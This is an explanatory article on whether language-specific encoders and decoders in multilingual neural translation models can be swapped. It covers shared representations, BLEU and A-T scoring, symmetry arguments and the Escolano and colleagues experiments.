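# Can encoders and decoders from multilingual translation models be swapped? Tests of a shared intermediate representation

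## Encoders, decoders and the idea of a common representation

Neural machine translation uses artificial neural networks to translate text. The networks learn the task from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. From the mid-2010s, the usual design had two parts. An *encoder* turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a *decoder* uses those vectors to generate the target sentence word by word. These vectors are the *intermediate representation*.

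A multilingual translation system can have a separate encoder and decoder for each language. If all the encoders produced a common representation, any encoder could work with any decoder, including one it had never trained with. Researchers have tested this in several ways and got different results, partly because they trained the encoders and decoders under different conditions and partly because "interchangeable" can mean more than one thing.

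### One sentence, step by step

To translate the French sentence "le chat dort sur le vieux canapé" ("the cat is asleep on the old sofa"), the system first cuts it into *tokens*, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. The main experiments in *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training* (Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2019) used a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens. This example treats every word as one token, so the French sentence has seven.

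The encoder looks up a starting vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. In the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all recent systems, several layers then revise the seven vectors together. Each layer mixes some information from the other tokens into every token's vector, so the vector for "dort" also comes to reflect that the sleeper is a cat. The encoder still outputs one vector per token, each with 512 numbers in the model of Escolano and colleagues.

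The decoder starts from a beginning-of-sentence marker. To choose a word, it compares its current state with each of the seven encoder vectors h₁ to h₇, turns the comparisons into weights a₁ to a₇ that add up to 1, and computes the weighted sum a₁h₁ + … + a₇h₇. This operation is called *attention*. A decoder about to write "asleep" might put most of the weight on the vector for "dort". A Transformer does this in several layers, each with several sets of weights, and uses transformed copies of the vectors. The decoder then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the output and repeats the procedure until it picks an end marker.

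The decoder also conditions on the words it has already generated, so it can produce fluent English even from vectors that carry no usable information about the source. Fluent output alone is therefore not evidence that an encoder and a decoder are compatible.

The English sentence has eight words, so an English encoder would give it eight vectors where the French encoder gave seven. The two encodings must be made the same size before they can be compared directly. One option is *padding*, which adds a blank vector to the shorter encoding. A position-by-position comparison then matches "dort" with "is" and "canapé" with "old". The other is *pooling*, which reduces each sentence to a single vector, usually by averaging. Averages are easy to compare, but the decoder in this design attends to the separate token vectors instead, and these can differ a good deal between two sentences with similar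 averages. Escolano and colleagues describe the encodings of a sentence and its translation as having the same number of vectors, which is true only if the token counts happen to match or the encodings have been padded or pooled.

### Why researchers wanted a common representation

The simplest way to cover N languages is to build a separate system for each direction of each language pair. Each language has N − 1 others to translate into, so this takes N(N − 1) systems. Using one encoder and one decoder per language takes only 2N *modules*, which are encoders or decoders that engineers can detach and reuse. Four languages need twelve systems or eight modules. The 102 languages covered by *Hy-MT3* (2026), a family of translation models from Tencent's Hunyuan team, would need 10,302 systems or 204 modules.

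The saving in data may matter more, because a new language would need parallel sentences with only one language already in the system. Suppose developers have Kazakh sentences with English translations, but none with Turkish translations. If a new Kazakh encoder learns to produce vectors that the existing English decoder can use, and the Turkish decoder works from the same representation, then the system should be able to translate Kazakh into Turkish without further training. This is called *zero-shot translation*, translation between two languages for which the model saw no parallel sentences. Escolano and colleagues had in mind aid workers who may suddenly need a language that few systems cover during disaster relief, and companies that want to add a language for a client without retraining everything else.

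An easier way to keep the number of systems linear in the number of languages is *pivot translation*, which translates in two steps through a third language. This is usually English, because much of the available data is *English-centred* (always has English on one side). For N languages, pivoting takes only 2(N − 1) systems. But it requires two translations, errors in the first carry over into the second, and the intermediate text can lose distinctions that both outer languages make. For example, French "tu" and "vous" both become "you" in English, so a German translator working from the English has to guess between "du" and "Sie". An *interlingua*, a representation of a sentence that is the same whatever its source language, would in principle avoid the need to go through English text.

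### Shared and language-specific models

Multilingual systems with separate modules for each language are called *language-specific models*. The main alternative, the *shared model*, uses one encoder and one decoder for all languages, and a tag on the source sentence usually tells the decoder which language to write. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Ranathunga, Lee and colleagues, 2021) called the shared design the state of the art for large systems at the time. It also described mixed designs, such as one encoder that feeds a separate decoder for each target language.

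Sharing reduces the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and languages with little data can benefit from what the model learns on others. Ranathunga and colleagues credit that benefit mainly to the model's learning an interlingua. That is plausible, but the benefit could also come from the decoder, since a decoder trained on more English will produce better English whatever the encoder does.

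Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multilingual Machine Translation* that adding a language to a shared model means retraining all of it, that the common vocabulary swells when the languages use different alphabets, and that quality can fall for the languages with the most data as more languages are added. Language-specific encoders and decoders need no common vocabulary and can be left unchanged when a language is added. But they transfer knowledge between languages less easily, so some designs put a shared attention component between them. Every language then depends on that component, which brings back part of the retraining problem.

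A shared model has only one encoder, so there is no other to swap in. Researchers can still test whether the encoder produces similar vectors for a sentence and its translation, and whether the decoder works on a language pair that was not in the training data.

Most leading translation systems now use large language models, typically decoder-only networks that read the source text and continue it with the translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside entrants to that year's competition used a large language model. Researchers still build models with the older encoder-decoder design. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project for 1,600 languages, tried both a decoder-only model and an encoder-decoder built from a language model.

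### Scoring a translation with BLEU

Any test of swapped modules needs a measure of translation quality. For most of the period in question, that measure was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed as a cheap substitute for human judges. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation.

The calculation finds the share of the output's single words that occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated word or sequence counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the output "the the the the the the the" has a single-word share of 2 out of 7 against "the cat is on the mat", rather than 7 out of 7. The calculation then takes the geometric mean of the four shares p₁ to p₄, which is the fourth root of their product. A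 penalty lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c) when c is no larger than r, and by 1 otherwise. Papineni and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, but most later work multiplies the score by 100.

Here are two possible outputs for the French sentence, scored against the reference "the cat is asleep on the old sofa".

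| | "the cat sleeps on the old sofa" | "the cat is awake on the old sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Two-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| Length factor | 0.867 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42.4 | 50.0 |

The correct translation scores lower than the one that means the opposite. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so a good paraphrase loses points, while a fatal error in one word lowers the score only slightly. Papineni and colleagues knew that scores for individual sentences were unreliable, and intended the measure for whole test sets, where such distortions partly cancel out. A score of 100 is also not a realistic target. In their tests, a human translator scored about 35 against four reference translations and about 26 against two. BLEU scores from different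 test sets are therefore hard to compare, but a difference between two systems on the same test set can be informative.

BLEU compares two texts, so it can also score one machine output against another. In 2019, Escolano and colleagues used it to compare two outputs from the same decoder. One came from *autoencoding*, in which the system encodes a sentence and decodes it back into the same language, and the other came from translating the same sentence from another language. Their *A-T score* is the BLEU score of the translation, with the autoencoding output as the reference.

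Three kinds of evaluation have largely replaced BLEU for judging translation quality. Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings. Language models can rate translations when prompted. The large competitions pay people to mark errors and give scores.

Newer automatic measures do not always agree with human ratings more closely than older ones. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement. For ranking whole systems, GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.849, BLEU 0.770 and a 2022 version of COMET 0.709. On individual passages, BLEU scored 0.543 and GPT-4.1 0.489. A year later, the best language-model judges led at both levels. According to WMT26 results reprinted in *Hy-MT3*, a judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 0.830 across the two levels, compared with 0.725 for a variant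 of BLEU and 0.736 for the same version of COMET. It also led clearly on individual passages. The 2026 organisers used a different statistic for passages, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2025. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, replaces learned metrics entirely with a language-model judge.

### What "interchangeable" can mean

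One claim is that a swapped encoder and decoder translate as well as a pair trained together. The direct test is *cross-decoding*, which feeds the output of one language's encoder to the decoder of another language, especially one it did not train with. Comparing the result with that of a pair trained together on similar data shows how much translation quality is lost by swapping, while a comparison with pivot translation shows only whether the swapped pair is worth using.

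A second claim is that two encoders give the same vectors for the same meaning. If this were exactly true, a decoder would write the same output whichever encoder supplied the vectors, but that output could still be bad. Two encoders that gave one identical vector to every sentence would match perfectly, but the decoder would have no information about what each sentence meant. Escolano and colleagues encountered a milder form of this collapse when they trained encoders to minimise the plain distance between their outputs. Identical vectors are also not necessary for good translation, since a decoder that trains with several encoders can learn to use what each of them produces.

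The third, weaker claim is that the vectors match after a simple conversion. The conversion might remove a *language offset*, a roughly constant displacement between the vectors of one language and those of another. Or it might be a *learned map*, a small trained function that turns one module's vectors into the form another expects. For vectors of 512 numbers, subtracting an offset takes 512 fixed values, whereas a general linear map has 262,144. The conversion has to be simple because a large enough network between the modules could itself be a translation model, and a match would then be almost no evidence about the modules themselves.

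Published descriptions do not always separate these claims. Escolano and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their modules "can be freely interchanged to work in all translation directions". But in their initial four-language system, every encoder had trained with the decoder of every other language, so swapping modules within that system does not test any pair that had not trained together.

### How separate was the training?

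How to interpret the result of a swap depends on how much contact the encoder and decoder had during training, which can range from none to a great deal. At one extreme, they come from separate systems trained fully independently. Success would be most surprising in this case, because translation training alone does not determine which of many equally good sets of vectors an encoder learns.

In *joint training* without shared parameters, the modules keep separate weights but are trained together. A training step might take a batch of French–German sentence pairs, run the French encoder and the German decoder, and adjust both to make the correct German words more probable. The next step may pair the French encoder with the Spanish decoder, so the French encoder has to produce vectors that work for several decoders. In 2019, Escolano and colleagues added autoencoding, in which each language's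 encoder and decoder are trained to reproduce the input sentence, and a term in the training objective that rewarded correlation between the two encoders' outputs. If the data lack a translation direction, joint training can leave that encoder–decoder pair untrained, and only such pairs test whether compatibility extends beyond the combinations used in training.

Developers can also use *incremental training*, in which they add a module later and train it against *frozen* modules, whose weights no longer change. To add Kazakh to an English–Turkish system, they connect a new Kazakh encoder to the finished English decoder and train only the encoder. Translating from Kazakh to Turkish then tests two modules that were never trained together, although each was trained with English. Developers can train a new decoder against a frozen encoder in the same way.

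The remaining arrangement is to train modules separately but to an agreed interface. Two teams might agree on a fixed target, such as the vectors that a published encoder assigns to each sentence. One team trains an encoder to reproduce those vectors and the other trains a decoder to translate from them, and neither needs the other's module or data. If the two modules then work together, it is largely because both teams used the same target.

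## Why modules trained apart need not fit together

Without an agreed target of this kind, ordinary translation training does not make separately trained modules compatible, because the training loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) depends only on the translations that an encoder and decoder produce together.

### The invertible-map argument

Suppose that an encoder E and a decoder D translate well together. Let Q be any *invertible* map on the vectors, meaning a transformation that a second map, Q⁻¹, undoes completely. Now build a new encoder that runs E and then applies Q to every token vector, and a new decoder that applies Q⁻¹ to every vector and then runs D. For a source sentence x, the new pair computes

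D(Q⁻¹(Q(E(x)))) = D(E(x)).

An encoder E and decoder D can be turned into a second pair by applying an invertible map Q to the encoder's output and undoing it at the decoder's input. Both pairs give every word the same probability, so they have the same loss, and which pair training reaches depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights. But the new encoder with the old decoder computes D(Q(E(x))), which can be a completely different sentence.

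Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020) point out in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* that applying the same invertible map after every encoder and its inverse before every decoder leaves all of a multilingual system's outputs unchanged. Their theorems therefore give bounds on translation error but do not guarantee that training will find any particular encoder.

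### A rotation by 90 degrees

Suppose two French–English systems, A and B, each handle only four sentences and translate them all perfectly. Each system represents a sentence as a vector of two numbers. B's vectors are A's rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x).

| Meaning of the French sentence | Encoder A | Encoder B | Output of encoder A with decoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
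| The cat is asleep | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | "the cat is awake" |
| The cat is awake | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | "the dog is awake" |
| The dog is asleep | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | "the cat is asleep" |
| The dog is awake | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | "the dog is asleep" |

Encoder A produces (1, 1) for "the cat is asleep". In system B, that vector represents "the cat is awake", so decoder B outputs the wrong sentence. All four outputs are fluent English but wrong. Rotating encoder A's vectors by 90 degrees before they reach decoder B turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1), and decoder B then outputs "the cat is asleep". The rotation also corrects the other three sentences.

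Both encoders use the same four points, so their overall distributions are identical if the sentences are equally frequent. Zhao and colleagues define a common representation by such distributions, so A and B match perfectly under their definition. They also prove that matching distributions can cause translation errors. For example, the English side of the French–English data might be mostly parliamentary debate and that of the Kazakh–English data mostly sport. If the distance between the two sets of English text is 0.6, on a scale from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), and the two encoders' distributions match exactly, then the error rates for the two language pairs must add up to at least 0.6. An error is any departure from the one correct translation.

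Real networks show the same kind of mismatch. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained an autoencoder that represented each image of a handwritten digit as two numbers, the coordinates of a point. The distances between these points were about the same after each run, but the coordinates were not. In another test, on four image datasets, pairing encoders with decoders from other runs raised the average reconstruction error from 1.58 to 100.56. With variational autoencoders, the swapped decoders often produced recognisable images of the wrong thing, much like the fluent but wrong sentences in the table.

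Moschella and colleagues also tried this with text. They trained a classifier to tell good product reviews from bad ones using vectors from an English encoder, and it scored 91.5 out of 100. With vectors from separately trained Spanish, French and Japanese encoders, it scored between 44 and 54, close to guessing. They then described each review by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts and trained the classifier on those similarities, which do not change when the vectors are rotated. The scores rose to 82.8 for Spanish, 78.5 for French and 65.7 for Japanese, so much of the original failure came from mismatched coordinates.

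### Which maps a Transformer allows

A real Transformer cannot produce every Q exactly, because of two features of the encoder. *Residual connections* add each layer's input to its output, so any change of coordinates has to be the same in all layers. *Normalisation* rescales the vectors between layers. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each vector by its length. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so a rotation gives the same result before or after this step, but stretching the vector along one axis does not. The decoder does not add to these limits, because its attention starts by multiplying the encoder's vectors by learned matrices, which can absorb Q⁻¹.

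*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that any *orthogonal* map (a rotation, a reflection or a combination of them) of its internal vectors leaves the output of an RMSNorm Transformer unchanged if the weights change to match. LayerNorm, the other common type of normalization, also subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them. This singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal, and most rotations move that direction, so the proof doesn't directly cover LayerNorm. *SliceGPT* gets around this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

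In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) worked out which orthogonal maps remain if the network has to keep its original form, including a learned scaling factor for each number in the vector. With LayerNorm, the maps can reorder the numbers and flip all their signs together. With RMSNorm, they can also flip each sign independently. The 90-degree rotation in the example swaps two numbers and flips one sign, so RMSNorm allows it and LayerNorm does not. Reordering alone still gives more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possibilities for vectors of 512 numbers.

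These exact symmetries account for only part of the mismatch between real networks. Sweeney compared language models from separate training runs and found no way to match whole vectors by reordering their coordinates and changing signs that carried over to new text. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had a stable match.

### How much training does determine

Other theoretical work suggests that training leaves less freedom than the invertible-map argument allows. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied the last vector in a network, f, from which the network computes word probabilities. The network also has a vector g for each word, and the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is (g₁ − g₂)·f. If two networks give the same probabilities, they agree on this value for every pair of words. With enough sufficiently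 different words, it follows that an invertible linear map turns one network's f into the other's. However, an encoder's output is not the last vector, since the whole decoder comes between it and the word probabilities.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended this kind of result to earlier layers. If training fully determines a model's outputs, the intermediate vectors from two runs match after a rotation, reflection or shift, up to an error of c√(2L + L²)Δ. L measures how much the later part of the network distorts small distances, while c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root is 0 when L is 0, about 0.46 when L is 0.1, and 1.73 when L is 1. If a decoder distorts distances only a little, a simple conversion could therefore remove the mismatch between runs, but without that conversion, a rotation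 is enough to make a direct swap fail.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure. It is probably large for translation decoders, which often must turn differently worded sentences into the same translation. Both theorems also assume perfect training and compare models of the same data, but encoders for different languages learn from different sentences.

### The graph of trained pairings

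The invertible-map argument can be extended to systems with many languages. The extension is an inference from how the loss works, not a published theorem. Draw a point for every encoder and every decoder, and a line between any two that trained together. For four languages with English-centred data and no autoencoding, this gives:

```
German encoder  ---+
French encoder  ---+--- English decoder
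Spanish encoder ---+

                   +--- German decoder
English encoder ---+--- French decoder
                   +--- Spanish decoder
```

The graph has two separate halves. If we apply Q after the German, French and Spanish encoders and Q⁻¹ before the English decoder, and leave the other four modules alone, all six trained directions work exactly as before and the loss is the same. But the German encoder's vectors are now in different coordinates from those the French decoder uses. Since nothing in the loss aligns the halves, translation should work well into and out of English and fail between the other languages.

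Connecting the 2N modules of N languages takes at least 2N − 1 lines, and English-centred data provide 2N − 2, one too few. Training an English autoencoder would join the two halves by linking the English encoder to the English decoder. A second hub language would also join them. For example, parallel data pairing German with French and with Spanish would add four lines between the halves. The system should then be able to translate between French and Spanish without any French–Spanish data. Escolano and colleagues later withheld language pairs from training, and their results fit the predictions for one hub and for two.

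Modules can score well in the directions they were trained on even if they don't fit together in other combinations. In *Revisiting Modularized Multilingual NMT to Meet Industrial Demands*, Lyu, Son and colleagues (2020) trained separate modules for four languages on English-centred data. These averaged 29.7 BLEU in the trained directions, almost the same as the 29.8 averaged by models built for a single direction. Lyu and colleagues argue that training on directions between all the languages is the key to a common representation.

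The prediction about autoencoding also has some support. In *Improving Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation on Language-specific Encoders-Decoders*, Liao, Shi and colleagues (2021) used English-centred data but also trained each language's modules to restore damaged sentences. Translation directions without training data averaged 31.2 BLEU on European Parliament text, compared with 29.9 for pivot translation, but 32.0 on United Nations text, compared with 34.2 for pivot translation. The encoders also shared six of their nine layers, so the experiment does not show what autoencoding would achieve alone.

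A theorem by Zhao and colleagues implies that English-centred data are enough, which seems to contradict the graph. But they define each decoder as the exact inverse of its language's encoder, which builds in the link that autoencoding would otherwise have to provide. Their own graph has one point per language and a line wherever parallel data exist. If it is connected and there is enough data, the error between any two languages is at most 2ρ² times the sum of the error limits on the steps between them, where ρ limits how much the modules can magnify small differences.

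### Directions a decoder does not use

The loss can align all the modules only if the graph is connected, but connection alone is not enough. Suppose one number in each vector distinguishes familiar from polite address. The German decoder uses this number to choose between "du" and "Sie", but the English decoder can ignore it because it writes "you" either way. If it does, and developers then train a Kazakh encoder against the frozen English decoder, the loss is the same whether the encoder sets that number to 1, −1 or 40. Kazakh also distinguishes familiar from polite "you", but nothing in this training makes the encoder record the difference in the form the German decoder uses. German translations from Kazakh may therefore still go wrong, even though the new encoder is connected to the rest of the graph.

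If a decoder uses the encoder's vectors only through a matrix W, then h and h + v produce the same output whenever Wv = 0. But a six-layer decoder applies twelve such matrices, two per layer, and it is unlikely that any nonzero v satisfies Wv = 0 for all of them. Directions that affect the output only slightly are more likely, and training adjusts the encoder's vectors only weakly along these directions.

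The theorems exclude this problem by assumption. Zhao and colleagues assume that decoders are invertible, so they lose no information. Roeder and colleagues require the word vectors to differ in as many independent directions as the representation has dimensions, which takes at least 513 words for vectors of 512 numbers.

A similar effect may explain why, in *Model Stitching* (2023), trained connecting layers could join parts of classifiers even between layers that were expected to be too different. The connecting layer may have to pass on only the information about the class, because the later layers need nothing else.

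Failed cross-decoding therefore does not prove that two encoders capture different meanings. The two encoders may hold the same information in different coordinates, in which case a simple learned map could restore the translation, or they may differ only in directions that one of the decoders never used.

In *Zero-Resource Translation with Multi-Lingual Neural Machine Translation*, Firat, Sankaran and colleagues (2016) trained separate encoders and decoders with a shared attention component, using only English–Spanish and English–French data. Sharing this component does not align the Spanish encoder with the French decoder, because each decoder has other weights of its own that can compensate for a change of coordinates. Direct translation from Spanish to French scored below 1 BLEU, compared with 20.4 for pivoting through English. Since the trained directions worked well, Firat and colleagues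 concluded that the Spanish encoder's vectors were good but incompatible with the French decoder. They then retrained only a copy of the attention component, on French sentences paired with machine-made Spanish translations, and direct translation became better than pivoting. The encoder had not changed, so its vectors must already have contained the information that the French decoder needed.

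## Comparing autoencoding with translation through the same decoder

Firat and colleagues' Spanish encoder and French decoder had never been trained together. When a decoder has been trained with two encoders, researchers can run a different test. They encode a sentence and its translation, pass each encoding to that decoder, and compare the outputs. Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa introduced this test with a Turkish–English model in *(Self-Attentive) Autoencoder-based Universal Language Representation for Machine Translation* (2018) and repeated it with a larger model in *Towards Interlingua Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

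They compared outputs instead of vectors because two training runs can leave the encodings at different average distances but translate about equally well.

### The test, step by step

For the English decoder, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take English sentences and their Turkish translations from a test set.
2. Run the English encoder on the English sentences and the Turkish encoder on the Turkish ones.
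3. Give both sets of encodings to the English decoder. It writes an autoencoding output from each English encoding and a translation from each Turkish one.
4. Score both sets of outputs with BLEU against the original English sentences.
5. Score the translations again, with the autoencoding outputs as the references. The result is the A-T score.

For the Turkish decoder, the languages change places. If the two encoders produced identical vectors, the A-T score would be 100.

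The original English sentence is both the input for autoencoding and the reference for scoring it, so the autoencoding score measures how exactly the model reproduces its input. All four encoder-decoder pairings in this model were trained together, so the test does not show how well untrained pairs would work.

### A loss with five terms

The model has separate Turkish and English modules with no shared parameters. Training minimises the sum

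L = L(en→en) + L(tr→tr) + L(en→tr) + L(tr→en) + d.

The first two terms are for autoencoding and the next two for translation. Each is a cross-entropy, which is low when the decoder gives the correct tokens high probability. The last term, d, measures how far apart the two encoders' outputs are. The version that worked best was the *correlation distance*, d = 1 − c, where

c = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

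Here, xᵢ and yᵢ are the two encodings of sentence pair i, x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the current training batch, and the sums run over the batch. Escolano and colleagues printed the formula with a misplaced bracket, so the version above follows their source, *Correlational Neural Networks* (Chandar, Khapra and colleagues, 2015).

For vectors, the calculation can be done one coordinate at a time. Suppose a coordinate has the values 1, 2 and 3 for three English sentences, and 110, 120 and 130 for their Turkish translations. The differences from the average are −1, 0 and 1 for English and −10, 0 and 10 for Turkish, so c = 20/√(2 × 200) = 1 and the distance is 0. The distance is 0 even though the two encoders' values are far apart, because the values rise and fall together. The term therefore rewards vectors that match after a shift and a rescaling, even if they aren't identical.

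Chandar and colleagues designed the correlation term for networks that learn from two versions of the same item, such as the left and right halves of an image of a digit. Their network had to reconstruct both halves from either one. They argued that training on reconstruction alone could leave parts of the network responding to only one half, and that training on correlation alone could produce vectors that reconstructed the halves poorly. They multiplied the correlation by an adjustable weight to keep it in the same range as the reconstruction errors, whereas Escolano and colleagues added the five terms without a weight.

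Translation has to handle differences in word order between the two languages, a difficulty that does not arise with image halves. Turkish, for example, usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence. Escolano and colleagues list this alignment problem as one possible reason why the two languages' encodings stayed apart, and leave open whether the encoders learn to reorder the tokens.

### Why plain distances made the encodings collapse

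Escolano and colleagues first tried more direct ways of bringing the encodings together. They tried the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates), the L2 distance (the straight-line distance), and a *discriminator*, an extra network that predicts which language an encoding came from.

All three failed in the same way. The encodings of all sentences ended up in one small region, so the decoder could no longer use them to determine which sentence to produce. It became a plain language model, predicting each word only from the words before it.

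A likely reason is that an encoder pair can reduce L1 and L2 distances without matching any sentences better. If both encoders multiply all their vectors by 0.1, the distances fall by 90%. A discriminator also cannot tell the languages apart if every sentence in both has nearly the same vector. Shrinking the vectors does not change their correlation, so it does not lower a correlation-based loss.

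Giving the distance less weight did not solve the problem. *From Bilingual to Multilingual Neural Machine Translation by Incremental Training* (2019), by the same researchers, explains that weights small enough to prevent the collapse were too small to produce encodings that both decoders could use.

A fourth measure, the largest difference between the two encodings, produced a working model, but it scored only 6.19 BLEU into Turkish and 10.38 into English, compared with 8.11 and 12.00 for the correlation distance. Ordinary Transformers, each trained for one direction, scored 8.32 and 12.03. Escolano and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder's vectors with the nearest entries from learned tables, which limits the encodings to a finite set. With the correlation distance, this version scored 7.45 into Turkish but only 7.56 into English, and the later experiments did not use it.

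### What the test found

The 2018 model used vectors of 128 numbers, and the 2019 model used vectors of 512. Both were trained on about 200,000 Turkish–English sentence pairs, which is very little for this kind of model.

| Model and decoder | Autoencoding | Translation | A-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, English | 63.32 | 12.00 | 11.90 |
| 2018, Turkish | 59.33 | 8.11 | 6.02 |
| 2019, English | 90.50 | 14.82 | 14.91 |
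| 2019, Turkish | 96.20 | 12.56 | 14.56 |

The low A-T scores are weak evidence that the system was still far from decoding out of a common representation, though Escolano and colleagues read them that way. In 2019, a Transformer of the same size trained only for Turkish to English scored 14.31, slightly below the joint model's 14.82. From English to Turkish, the dedicated model scored 11.85 and the joint model 12.56. The joint model's Turkish encoder and English decoder thus worked together at least as well as a dedicated pair, so the low translation scores are mostly due to the small training set and the difficulty of the language pair.

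The joint model's advantage depended on its size. With the same subword vocabulary but vectors of only 128 numbers, it scored 7.91 into Turkish and 10.43 into English, well below the dedicated models' 9.55 and 13.76. An encoder may need more capacity if two decoders use its output.

It is not clear whether autoencoding helps translation. Escolano and colleagues retrained the larger model without the two autoencoding terms, and its scores fell from 12.56 to 12.16 into Turkish and from 14.82 to 14.21 into English. They describe the reduced model as still better than the baseline, but this is true only into Turkish, because the baseline scored slightly higher into English, at 14.31. Differences this small can arise by chance between training runs.

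Results from a Spanish–English model suggested the opposite. Trained on 15 million sentence pairs, it autoencoded almost perfectly, at 98.21 BLEU for English and 97.44 for Spanish. But it scored only 29.70 from Spanish to English and 30.74 from English to Spanish, compared with 32.60 and 32.90 for dedicated models. Escolano and colleagues suspected that autoencoding was hurting translation, because encoders added later and trained only to translate lost less translation quality. They did not test this by removing the autoencoding terms from the Spanish–English model. The extra training in generating its language may help a decoder that has only 200,000 sentence pairs to learn from, but may add little when there are 15 million.

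The researchers eventually stopped forcing the representations to be similar. In a blog post about the Turkish, English and Kazakh experiments, Costa-jussà wrote that, contrary to expectations, modules might be compatible without a common representation. Escolano and colleagues' later four-language system has no distance term, and it scored on average 0.4 BLEU higher than a shared model in the directions it was trained on. Without the term, training also no longer required sentences translated into all the initial languages.

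### What A-T adds to the translation score

If autoencoding is perfect, its output is the reference sentence. The A-T score and the ordinary translation score then compare the translation with the same text, so they are equal. They can differ only where autoencoding makes mistakes.

The table below gives three cases for the reference "the cat is asleep on the old sofa".

| Autoencoding output | Translation output | Autoencoding | Translation | A-T |
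|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat is asleep on the old sofa" | "the cat sleeps on the old sofa" | 100 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| "a cat is asleep on the old sofa" | "the cat sleeps on the old sofa" | 84.1 | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| "a cat is asleep on the old sofa" | "a cat sleeps on the old sofa" | 84.1 | 37.7 | 42.4 |

The A-T score is lower than the translation score when only the autoencoding output has the wrong article. It is higher when both outputs have the wrong article, because the decoder has made the same mistake in both.

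Most of the published results fit this pattern. The 2018 Turkish decoder made many autoencoding errors, and its A-T score was about two points below its translation score. For the 2019 English decoder, the two scores differ by 0.09. The rise in its A-T score, from 11.90 in 2018 to 14.91 in 2019, therefore adds almost no information about the encoders beyond the rise in its translation score.

The 2019 Turkish decoder is the exception. Its autoencoding was the most accurate of the four, so its A-T score should be close to its translation score of 12.56, but it is 14.56. Shared mistakes could account for the gap only if they were concentrated in the few places where the autoencoding output differs from the reference. Escolano and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may be a typing error, since the two scores differ in only one digit.

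### Wording that the other language cannot supply

Even a perfect Turkish encoder could not bring the A-T score near 100. The Turkish sentence "kedi eski kanepede uyuyor" can be translated as "the cat is asleep on the old sofa" or "the cat is sleeping on the old couch". The Turkish does not determine which of these the test set contains, whereas the English encoder receives the exact words.

Human translators differ in the same way. In *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, Thompson and Post (2020) used a set of Chinese news texts with two human translations into English, which scored only 17.1 BLEU against each other. A perfect English autoencoder given the second translation would reproduce it exactly, scoring 100 against its input but only 17.1 against the first translation. Much of the 76-point gap between autoencoding and translation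 in the 2019 English results could therefore exist even if the two encoders represented meaning identically.

The two goals of the loss also conflict. In a strict interlingua, "asleep on the old sofa" and "sleeping on the old couch" would have the same encoding if they had the same Turkish translation, so the decoder would have no information about which one to reproduce. An autoencoding score above 90 means that the English encodings preserve such differences in wording, so they cannot be a strict interlingua. They could still contain meaning shared across languages as well as details of the English wording, but the A-T score does not separate the two.

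### Copying and noisy input

A model can autoencode well without representing meaning. The encoder only has to pass on each token and its position, and the decoder can write the tokens out in order. A model can copy the word "bank" without distinguishing the financial sense from the river sense, but translating it into Turkish requires that distinction because Turkish uses different words for the two.

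Kim, Petrov and colleagues (2019), in *Pivot-based Transfer Learning for Neural Machine Translation between Non-English Languages*, tried to prevent copying by damaging the input. They trained one encoder on both French and English sentences, with a decoder that produced only English. In the English input, they deleted each token with 10% probability, replaced tokens with a blank with 10% probability, and shuffled the order so that no token moved more than three places. The decoder had to produce the undamaged sentence, which requires using the context to find missing words and restore the order.

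They then froze the encoder, trained a German decoder on English–German data and translated French into German, a direction with no training data. The translations scored 15.9 BLEU when the English input during autoencoding was clean and 18.0 when it was damaged. When the English sentences came from a separate collection with no French translations, the scores were 15.7 and 17.5.

The improvement is consistent with the idea that clean autoencoding encourages copying, but noise also makes the training data more varied, which may help by itself. Clean autoencoding was still useful, since the same procedure without any autoencoding scored lower, at 11.5. Kim and colleagues used a single encoder for French and English, so it is unclear how much noise would help the fully separate encoders of Escolano and colleagues.

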